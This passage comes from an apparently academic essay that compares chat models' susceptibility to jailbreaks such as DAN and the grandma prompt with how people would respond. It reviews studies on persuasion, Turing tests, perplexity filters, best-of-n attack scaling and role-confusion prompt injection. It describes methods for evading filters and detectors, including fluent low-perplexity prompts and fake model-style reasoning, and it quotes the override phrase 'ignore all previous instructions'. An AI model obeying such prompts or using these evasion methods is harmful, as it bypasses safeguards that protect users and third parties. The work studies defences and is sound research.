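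The theorem therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on a chat model today. Cohen and colleagues say that the learner it describes would take too much computation to run exactly, and that nobody has yet worked out the approximations it would need.

### Does the bound cover only advanced imitators?

Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction concerns very advanced imitators, so its defenders can dismiss Dolly and GPT-3.5 as poor copies. This reply is partly convincing, because a system that models people well might predict how a receptionist would respond to DAN without having seen an example, just as a new hotel manager could make a good guess. In the example above, such a system would give the playful theory little weight from the start.

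*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives the reply some support, since it shows that the gap between the learner and the demonstrator eventually closes. But this result depends on the learner being able to ask about new situations, so an imitator that learns from a fixed set of recordings has no such guarantee, however capable it is.

Evidence from chat models points against relying on capability alone. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5, yet the average jailbreak succeeded 68.5% of the time on both. Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. They add that it could make mismatched generalization worse by giving models more abilities that safety training does not cover. The sceptic cannot accept this as evidence about imitators, and by the same standard cannot count the later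 fall in jailbreak success as a sign that better models imitate people more faithfully.

"Advanced" could also come to mean "has not failed yet". To avoid this, a defender of the bound would have to name a test beforehand, such as whether judges can tell the system's replies from the demonstrators', including replies to strange requests.

If, as sceptics argue, post-training has changed chat models so much that DAN is not evidence against the bound, then developers cannot cite the bound as a reason to trust those models. One could take a middle position, since the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps a chat model partly an imitator. The bound would then give partial protection, and DAN would be partial evidence against it.

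Researchers already use language models to imitate people, such as survey respondents and the users of other software, and Kang and colleagues recommend base models for this work. Base models would also allow a fairer test of the bound, because post-training could not explain any gap between their behaviour and that of humans. A researcher could give a base model a transcript in which a human employee receives the DAN prompt, have it write the employee's reply many times, and compare the results with what real employees write.

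## Whether people would comply with the same requests

Whether a model complied with DAN more often than people would depends on which people it is compared with. Section 3 compared chat models with human assistants, section 4 compared them with writers of fiction, and the two comparisons suggested opposite answers. No published study appears to have given people and models the same jailbreak prompts and counted how often each complied. The available evidence comes from situations that only partly resemble a role-play jailbreak.

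### Four groups to compare with

Most regulars on a role-play forum who received the DAN prompt, followed by a question about how to commit a fraud, would probably play along, since they came to role-play, and would invent the method. A model that answers in DAN's voice is doing what they would do, and refusing would be unusual in this group. The same people might respond to the grandma prompt by writing a fond old lady with a nonsensical recipe. A model that plays along with either prompt differs from them mainly by getting the details right.

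A novelist has more time than a forum regular and a reputation to protect. Many novelists would turn down the request or leave a working method out of the scene, so a model that usually supplies one behaves more like a forum regular than a novelist. The grandma prompt would probably appeal to novelists more than DAN would, because a grieving grandchild gives them the start of a story.

A help desk employee who receives the DAN prompt is at work and may be held accountable for the response. The prompt gives no reason to break the rules, so nearly all employees would presumably ignore it or laugh it off. If so, the average jailbreak's 52% success rate on GPT-3.5 for questions about illegal activity was far outside the human range. The grandma prompt is harder to judge because it works partly by deception, and whether people would comply depends on what the user asks for. Some employees would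 bend a rule for a bereaved caller who wanted a dead relative's photographs, but few would explain how to make a weapon, however sad the story.

Developers also pay contractors to write or rate sample answers. A contractor who saw DAN on a worksheet, with the company's guidelines to hand and no caller to please, would probably write a refusal to both prompts. Compared with this group, almost any compliance looks like a failure. But the contractor is describing what an assistant ought to do, which is close to the norm reading, and might act differently on the phone at the end of a long shift.

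A chat model learned from people in all these positions, so its training does not settle which of them to compare it with. Forum regulars and novelists seem the natural comparison for a base model, since they wrote most of the documents that resemble DAN. The employees matter more to a company that uses a help-desk chatbot, because customers can act on what the chatbot tells them.

### Jailbreak phrases in Turing tests

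In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a person from a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, 2026), Jones and Bergen had each judge talk to a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes and then decide which was human. They analysed 1,023 games played by undergraduates and paid online participants.

When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, judges chose it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. Without the character, the rates were only 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. GPT-4o, also without a character, was chosen 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In a further 15-minute test, judges chose GPT-5 with the character 59% of the time.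 The right prompt can evidently make a chat model imitate people convincingly in ordinary conversation.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a stock jailbreak phrase like "ignore all previous instructions". This is what we would expect if models copy people well on familiar input and badly on unfamiliar input.

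The evidence is thin, though. Few judges used these strategies, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the phrases exposed the models or skilful judges happened to use them. Unlike DAN, the phrases were short commands with no story, and the models were already playing a human, so obeying meant dropping a character rather than taking one on. A correct guess also doesn't show that the model obeyed, since a stiff refusal could give it away just as easily.

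The win rates are also an imperfect measure of imitation, because GPT-4.5 could not have beaten real people by being exactly like them. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. A model could fit that idea very well and still differ from people in how often it agrees to help with a crime.

An earlier online game came closer to testing DAN on both people and models. In *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. According to AI21 Labs, which ran the game, some players asked their partners for help with illegal activities or for offensive language, and some told them to enter "DAN mode". The players expected a person to dismiss such a command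 and a bot to dodge or obey it.

AI21 Labs did not report how often human or bot partners complied, and the game's design would make a fair count difficult. Jannai and colleagues explain that a moderation service removed flagged material from the bots' replies and ended the chat when a player's message was flagged. Messages were also limited to 100 characters, far too few for a full DAN prompt.

The players' behaviour also casts doubt on the idea that people dismiss such commands. Many players pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. Some who were told to enter DAN mode may well have played along for fun. That would be normal human behaviour in a game between strangers, but weak evidence of how an employee at a help desk would respond.

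### A persuasion study with no human group

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, also published in PNAS, tested whether ordinary persuasion works on chat models. They asked three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances. The prompts used seven principles of persuasion from psychological research on people: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

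For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the test of unity, for example, the person asking was the character's sister in one version and a stranger in the other. They ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people.

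Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones, and all seven principles increased it. Unity raised it from 23% to 45%, while liking, which relied on praise, raised it only from 19% to 26%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, in which the model had already answered a milder request. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because the results depended a good deal on the wording of each prompt.

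The matched controls are a strength. In most studies of jailbreaks, the prompt with a story is also much longer than the plain question, so length or clutter could explain some of the effect. Here the added element was usually small. The 35.3% does not measure how often these models answer forbidden questions in general, because Meincke and colleagues deliberately picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied.

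Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure as people do, but without human experience or understanding. Their account of the study doesn't mention giving the same requests to people. The claim therefore depends on earlier research showing that the same principles of persuasion influence people in the same direction, and on an explanation of how models might have learned to respond this way. Models are trained on many examples of people deferring to experts or doing favours for relatives, and human raters then reward them for polite and cooperative answers.

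This is reasonable evidence that the effect runs in the same direction in people. It doesn't show that the effect is the same size, which is what the frequency reading is about. A group of chemistry students might show a rise of more or less than 16 points. The matching human situation is also hard to identify. In the test of authority, the person asking was Marie Curie, who died in 1934, so a human reader would have taken the request as an invitation to a story, not an order from an expert.

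All seven principles work on people. A stronger test of the parahuman claim would also include appeals that don't work on people. If those appeals worked on models too, the models' susceptibility would look less human.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, show what a matched human group can add. They used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system and some without. They then gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with a description of each participant. The labels shifted the ratings of both the people and all three models, but they accounted for about 0.3% of the relevant variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in those of a small Llama model. Without the human group, researchers could have reported that all three models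 respond to credibility labels like people, and missed that the labels accounted for more than fifty times as large a share of the variation in the Llama model's ratings as in people's.

A model can also produce a human pattern because its training data describes the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which about a third of people went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes after first stating the correct answer. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

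The sample prompts from the persuasion study don't name the principles, so this explanation is less natural there. Still, it is risky to infer a general human-like weakness from one human-like result. In Bose's results, gpt-oss-120B showed no sign of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because one has already spent money on it, although the effect is well established in people.

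### How often people yield

People also do harmful things under pressure. The best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which participants believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer and to raise the voltage every time. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In one version, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the victim's screams.

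Milgram's experiments suggest that most people will electrocute a stranger on request, so a critic of section 3's argument could say we should be slow to assume that a person would refuse DAN. But Milgram's participants had agreed to take part, were in a laboratory with an authority beside them, and reached the worst act by small steps. Someone who types DAN into a chatbot has no standing to give orders and usually asks for the forbidden thing at once. According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018), the traditional explanation for the participants' obedience is that people enter an "agentic state", in which they attend only to the authority's demands. Many psychologists dispute this, but if it is right, there is little reason to expect people to obey an anonymous user in the same way.

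A later version of the experiment is closer to role play, because the participants knew that the victim wasn't real. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, put participants in a virtual room with a computer-generated woman who answered memory questions. Of the 23 people who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks, even though she protested and asked to stop. Another 11 people communicated with her only by text, and all 11 gave every shock.

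The woman made no protests in the text version, so that group's results don't show that people will do anything to a character on a screen, or what effect text alone has. In the other group, 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop at some point, and their heart rates and skin responses showed signs of stress. People can evidently be uncomfortable with what they do in a fiction and still carry on, a little like a model that represents a request as harmful while answering as DAN.

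The analogy fails at the most important point, because the participants knew that pressing the button in the virtual room would hurt nobody, while someone can use a correct answer to a forbidden question to hurt people outside the conversation.

Language models can reproduce Milgram's result too. *PAVE* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Aher and colleagues gave GPT models the personas of participants, and the models kept giving stronger shocks when an authority told them to. Given Bose's results, this is hard to interpret, because Milgram's experiment is at least as famous as Asch's and the models' training data will have included many accounts of its outcome.

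Social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access, is a better parallel for the grandma prompt. Both rely on a false story, and con artists succeed fairly often, as section 3 noted. But the victim usually thinks the request is routine. Someone who clicks a link in a fake invoice is being careless, not knowingly explaining how to make a poison. Success rates also depend so much on the pretext and the size of the request that no single figure could serve as a human baseline for jailbreaks.

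The number of attempts also matters. At the hotel from section 1, a caller who tries one sad story after another will soon make the receptionist suspicious, and she may warn her colleagues. A user can try the same stories on a chatbot in a hundred separate conversations, each of which the model starts with no memory of the others. Even if the model and the receptionist gave in equally often to a first attempt, the user would have a much better chance of eventually getting an answer from the model. Under the frequency reading, which compares single situations, the two would be equal, but the difference matters to anyone relying on that reading for safety.

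### Models and human authors in the same story

Testing the view that models imitate fiction faithfully requires comparing them with human authors. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut off 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts somewhat past the middle, had language models play the characters from there, and compared the results with what the human authors had written. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on all 40 stories.

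Another model scored the originals and the models' versions on mood, plot intensity, warmth of relationships and how close the main conflict was to being settled. On average, all six models scored below the human authors on all four scales. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas the authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. The author has her accept it, but under all six models she has neither accepted nor refused by the end.

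Zhang and colleagues also examined 3,846 individual choices. A judge model rated how forcefully each character should act, based on a description of the character. In about one in six of the choices where the character had stayed recognisable, the description called for crossing a line, for example by force, theft or deception. The models crossed it in 80% of those cases and did something milder in the rest. GPT-5.5 crossed it least often, at 64%. When the researchers removed the description and left only the facts of the situation, the models crossed the line 66% of the time.

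These figures compare caution with a description of the character, not with what the author had the character do. Only the whole stories allow a comparison with human authors, and it isn't quite even, because an author usually knows where a story is going, while nothing in the simulation steered the plot towards an ending. A group of human improvisers, each playing one character, might also have talked in circles. Finding out whether the model or the setup caused the circling would require putting people into the same simulation.

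Still, the results fit poorly with the simplest form of the view in section 4. If these models copied human fiction faithfully, their characters would take about as many risks as the characters people write. They took fewer, which suggests that the trained assistant still influences what the characters do. So a model can depart from human authors without becoming more dangerous, and a recent model may imitate a villain poorly because it is too well behaved.

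DAN was a different task, though, because no user in these stories wanted a forbidden answer, and a character who steals something in a drama gives the reader nothing to misuse. The six models are also about three years newer than the ones that made DAN famous, and GPT-3.5 may have taken on roles more readily.

### Small changes of wording

If a model responds to the wording of a request and a person responds to its meaning, they could agree on familiar cases but differ on new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 short descriptions of good and bad actions, each paired with a second version that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the first version did so "to shave him" in the second.

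A group of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. On the originals, the models' ratings correlated with the people's at 0.97 or higher. On the altered versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

The table gives the average change in rating between the two versions, on this nine-point scale.

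| Who gave the ratings | Average change |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 |

Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments so that it would answer as people do. The extra training seems to have made little difference here. People rated setting traps for stray cats −2.78 on average, and GPT-4o mini rated it −3.96. When the cats were changed to rats, people rated the action slightly good, at 1.24, while GPT-4o mini still rated it bad, at −1.59.

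In this study, the models' answers changed too little when the meaning changed, whereas with DAN the answer changes a great deal even though the request is just as harmful. These opposite errors could come from the same weakness, if models rely more than people do on how familiar a piece of text looks. The altered sentences looked like common examples of good or bad conduct, and the DAN prompt looked unlike the requests that models had learned to refuse.

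The study tested judgements, not conduct, and people often do things they would rate as wrong. Some of the altered sentences were also very odd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. All four models are from 2025 or before, and newer ones may read more carefully. Still, a near-perfect match on 30 familiar items was a very poor guide to what the same models would do once the items changed, so a model's success at imitating people in everyday conversation is weak evidence of how it would respond to a prompt like DAN.

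### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give people and models the same prompts under the same rules. The information people are told to protect could be harmless. For example, an experimenter could ask them to staff a hotel's chat line and tell them never to give out a particular room number, then send them DAN, the grandma story or a plain request for the number. A model would receive the same rules, room number and messages. For the comparison with fiction, the experimenter could give the same prompts to a second group who had agreed only to take part in a role-play thread.

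The number of people needed depends on how much the model's rate of giving in differs from theirs. Suppose 2% of the staff would give in to DAN, the invented rate from section 3. If a model gave in 52% of the time, about 20 people and 20 conversations with the model would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the model gave in 3.5% of the time, as with role-play framing in the 2025 tests by Gasmi and colleagues, the experimenter would need around 1,900 of each, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The frequency reading would have been easy to test on the models of 2023, but testing it has become much harder as models have improved.

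The stakes would be harder to match. Someone who reveals a made-up room number in an experiment knows that no guest is in danger, just as the participants in the virtual Milgram study knew that no one was in pain. People might therefore give in more often than real receptionists would, which would make the model look more human than it is. Some existing records partly avoid this problem because nobody collected them to study jailbreaks. Jones and Bergen have published the full transcripts of their games, in which judges could send the same phrase to a person and a model within seconds of each other. Researchers could tally how each replied.

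## Whether these prompts are ordinary human input

The repair in section 1 was to give an imitator only humanlike input, so DAN and the grandma prompt count against that repair only if they are humanlike. Whether they are depends on whether "humanlike" means written by a person, statistically typical of what people write, or the kind of thing one person says to another.

### Three meanings of "humanlike"

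Ordinary users wrote both prompts, so both are humanlike in the first sense. But an operator would struggle to enforce a rule about who wrote a text, because programs can now write fluent role-play requests too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks. One of its successful prompts presented the forbidden request as material for a spy thriller, and a reader could not tell from the wording that a program wrote it.

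A statistically typical text resembles human writing in its choice and order of words. DAN and the grandma prompt both consist of ordinary English sentences, so they are probably typical in this sense.

DAN is much less ordinary as something one person might say to another. It addresses a machine about the machine's own rules, and hardly anyone had written such a message before 2022. Novelists had written conversations with robots, and people have always tried to talk each other out of following rules, but they don't ask each other to answer every question twice, once as themselves and once as someone the rules don't bind. The grandma prompt is closer to normal conversation, since people do tell each other how much they miss someone and ask for familiar stories, though what the grandmother is supposed to recite is odd.

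DAN has also become more typical. The web now contains many copies of it, so recent training data probably includes it many times. But chatbots wrote most of the replies that appear with those copies, so a model would learn little from them about how a person would respond.

Even a rule that allowed only what people say to each other would let through some requests that developers have tried to block. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its model Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, the model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code", and they then did further work by hand (quoted in Willison, 2026). Programmers ask each other to fix code every day. Moussouris did not think the testers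 had jailbroken the model, because defenders need it to find and fix such flaws.

| Input | Written by a person | Typical of human text | Something one person says to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from an optimiser | No | No | No |
| Fluent role-play request from a program | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| DAN | Yes | Probably | No |
| Grandma prompt | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Request to fix some code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

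### Perplexity filters

Engineers usually test whether text is typical by measuring its perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts it. For a text x of t tokens, the definition is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

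Perplexity has little to do with what a text means, and a typo can raise it far more than reversing the opinion does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, gives a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for the first sentence when "good" has an extra d.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with suffixes from an optimiser, 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the prompts with optimised suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000, while the human-written jailbreaks scored about as low as ordinary text.

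A simple perplexity cut-off would have blocked many innocent prompts, because misspellings and very short messages can score higher than attacks. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier that used both perplexity and length. On the test prompts, it caught 355 of the 359 attacks from the optimiser and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. It had seen only a few dozen other human-written jailbreaks in training, and their perplexity and length were similar to those of ordinary prompts.

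Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can also hide a short strange passage. If 535 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 30 come before 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 36. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* therefore tests a second filter that checks the text ten tokens at a time. When the researchers made the optimiser favour predictable text, almost all of its strings got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the second one. Pushing the optimiser any further in that direction ruined the attack. On average, the two filters also rejected 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively.

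Attackers have since found easier ways to produce fluent text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as effectively a requirement for attacks now, and notes that many attack methods enforce it implicitly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of innocent text against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something an AI reads for its user, such as an email. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack programs wrote natural language, so the filter had nothing unusual to detect.

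Determined attackers get past detectors trained on examples of attacks, too. Nasr and colleagues tested four such detectors against prompt injections and gave their search program the detectors' scores as feedback. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a stricter detector would also have blocked more innocent text.

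### How users found prompts that worked

People wrote DAN, but they did not pick it at random from everything people write. They tried many prompts and shared the ones that worked. Suppose that only 1 prompt in 1,000 works and users try 5,000. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3%. On average, five prompts would work, and those are the ones people would share. Someone who read only the forum would see a model that always gives in, although it had refused 99.9% of what people tried.

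The numbers are invented. Real attempts are also not independent, because users copy and vary prompts that already work. They probably find working prompts much faster this way than by random guessing.

The calculation gives the same 99.3% if every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working each time someone sends it. But then the prompt in the screenshot worked by chance and would almost always fail for the next user. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much chance can matter in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small chat models without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

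A single screenshot of DAN is weak evidence that the prompt worked reliably. The JailbreakHub success rates are much less likely to be due to luck, because Shen and colleagues chose the prompts first and then repeated every question five times with each prompt.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how much more effective the best attack becomes as attackers try more prompts. They measured how often each prompt produced the unwanted behaviour. If Q(n) is the rate that only one prompt in n reaches, they found roughly that

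$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they estimate from a small test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works one time in a million and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The formula then predicts that the best in 10,000 works about one time in 460, and the best in 100,000 about one time in 60.

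Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. A language model wrote the prompts, so the numbers could be quite different for human users. But the pattern suggests that a prompt from a large, busy forum will be far more effective than a typical attempt, even if nobody on the forum is especially skilled.

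On the frequency reading, a model's response to a jailbreak prompt still counts as evidence even though users kept the prompts that worked. The comparison is between the model and people who receive the same prompt, however many other prompts failed. Con artists also drop the stories that don't work. Selection does affect how often we should expect the bound to fail in normal use, because most people who talk to a chatbot aren't sending the best prompt from a forum.

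### Average and worst cases

There are two ways to ask whether a model behaves well on human text. Let D(x) be the share of human prompts that have the wording x, let f(x) be how often the model misbehaves when it receives x, and let S be the set of prompts that a filter allows. Then

$$\text{average}=\sum_x D(x)\,f(x),\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{x\in S} f(x)$$

Training mainly reduces an imitator's average error over the training text. If users send prompts like those in the training text, in similar proportions, the model should usually respond much as people would. Keeping out strange input helps keep prompts similar to the training text, so it can secure good average behaviour.

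A model that rarely misbehaves on average can still misbehave many times. If it misbehaves on 1 prompt in 10,000 on average, up to 1 prompt in 5,000 could make it misbehave at least half the time. A service that received a billion prompts a day could receive up to 200,000 such prompts daily, even if none of its users were attackers.

Restricting inputs to S does not protect against the worst case, because S is still enormous and an attacker can choose any prompt in it. The average jailbreak in JailbreakHub is 555 tokens long, and at a perplexity of 30 there are roughly 30<sup>555</sup>, or about 10<sup>820</sup>, texts of that length. A perplexity filter removes almost all possible strings of characters, but nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the fluent ones that remain.

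Texts that look interchangeable to a person can also affect a model very differently. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully about once in 8 million attempts with the original wording, but 28% of the time with the most effective rewording. The rewordings generally meant the same as the originals, so a person who refused one version would presumably refuse the others.

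Developers have to search for the worst case to learn anything about it. In the tests that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, Anthropic asked people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on all eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. According to Willison, Anthropic still maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. That is encouraging, but the result depends on how hard people have looked as well as on the model. The learner in section 5 instead handles the worst case by asking a human when its theories disagree.

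### People and programs as attackers

People who type ordinary sentences have done better than programs that search for attacks, which suggests that gibberish is not the main danger. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks on four models that had extra defences. Up to three testers worked on each harmful request, for at most 30 minutes each.

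Li and colleagues ran both human and automated attacks on three models. On those models, the human success rate was between 20 and 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of all six automated programs. On the fourth model, human testers succeeded 70.4% of the time, whereas the model's makers had reported no successful automated attacks.

Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the testers could hold a long conversation while the programs had only one message. Of the successful human attacks, 92% took more than one message. A filter that checks messages one at a time may miss such attacks, since each message can be quite ordinary even when the conversation is heading toward something forbidden. But the testers were not ordinary users, as most had tested at least three leading models before release.

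Nasr and colleagues reported a similar gap a year later. They ran a competition with over 500 participants and compared the results with those of a search program on a selection of tasks. The program succeeded on 69% of the tasks, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. A task counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the same selection effect applies here.

By July 2026, people were no longer clearly better than models at writing attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The researchers took a set of prompt injections written by human testers and replaced the attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red, which succeeded substantially more often. The paper adds that this does not make GPT-Red better than human testers in general. The test also involved hidden instructions, not role play.

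Nasr and colleagues describe human testing and automated attacks as versions of the same loop, in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, selects promising prompts and updates the method. By that description, the Reddit users who kept revising DAN were also running a search, but more slowly and by hand. Section 1 contrasted text that people write with strings that a search algorithm finds, but DAN is both human writing and the product of a search.

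This makes the prompt a less ordinary sample of human writing than its plain English suggests. But the repair still fails, because a filter can use only the text of DAN, which does not show how many other prompts people tried first.

### Role confusion

Some recent experiments suggest that readable text can contain signals that strongly affect a model but hardly affect a person. A chat model receives its instructions, the user's message, any web pages it has fetched and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text, with tags that mark where each part came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely heavily on the style of a passage to judge its source, even when the tag indicates a different source.

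The main test added fake reasoning to a harmful request, written by another language model to resemble the target model's private reasoning and give an excuse for answering. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on six OpenAI models that almost always refused the same requests without the fake reasoning. Absurd excuses worked nearly as well as plausible ones, so the models' answers did not seem to depend on the merits of the argument.

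The researchers then had a language model restyle the fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target model. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues call the change "nearly invisible to humans", because both versions mean the same thing to a human reader.

A simple classifier was trained on passages that were identical except for their tags, so that it could learn only the tags' effect on a model's internal numbers. In a conversation about gardening with correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning, on average, an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

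This fits the account in section 4 and may help explain why paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak often weakens it. If style is part of the evidence about who is speaking, a paraphrase can remove that evidence without changing the character the prompt describes. However, Ye and colleagues did not test DAN, which openly describes a new character instead of imitating the model's reasoning.

The models in these tests date from late 2025 or earlier. Ye and colleagues say that leading commercial models can now mostly resist the attack. They think those models have learned not to rely on reasoning that sounds unlike their own, but still do not reliably identify where text came from.

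The problem with the repair is that what looks natural to a person is a poor guide to what is familiar to a model. Human reviewers who checked every prompt might well reject fake reasoning as a strange thing for a user to send. But they would have no obvious reason to treat the two versions differently, even though one worked six times as often as the other.
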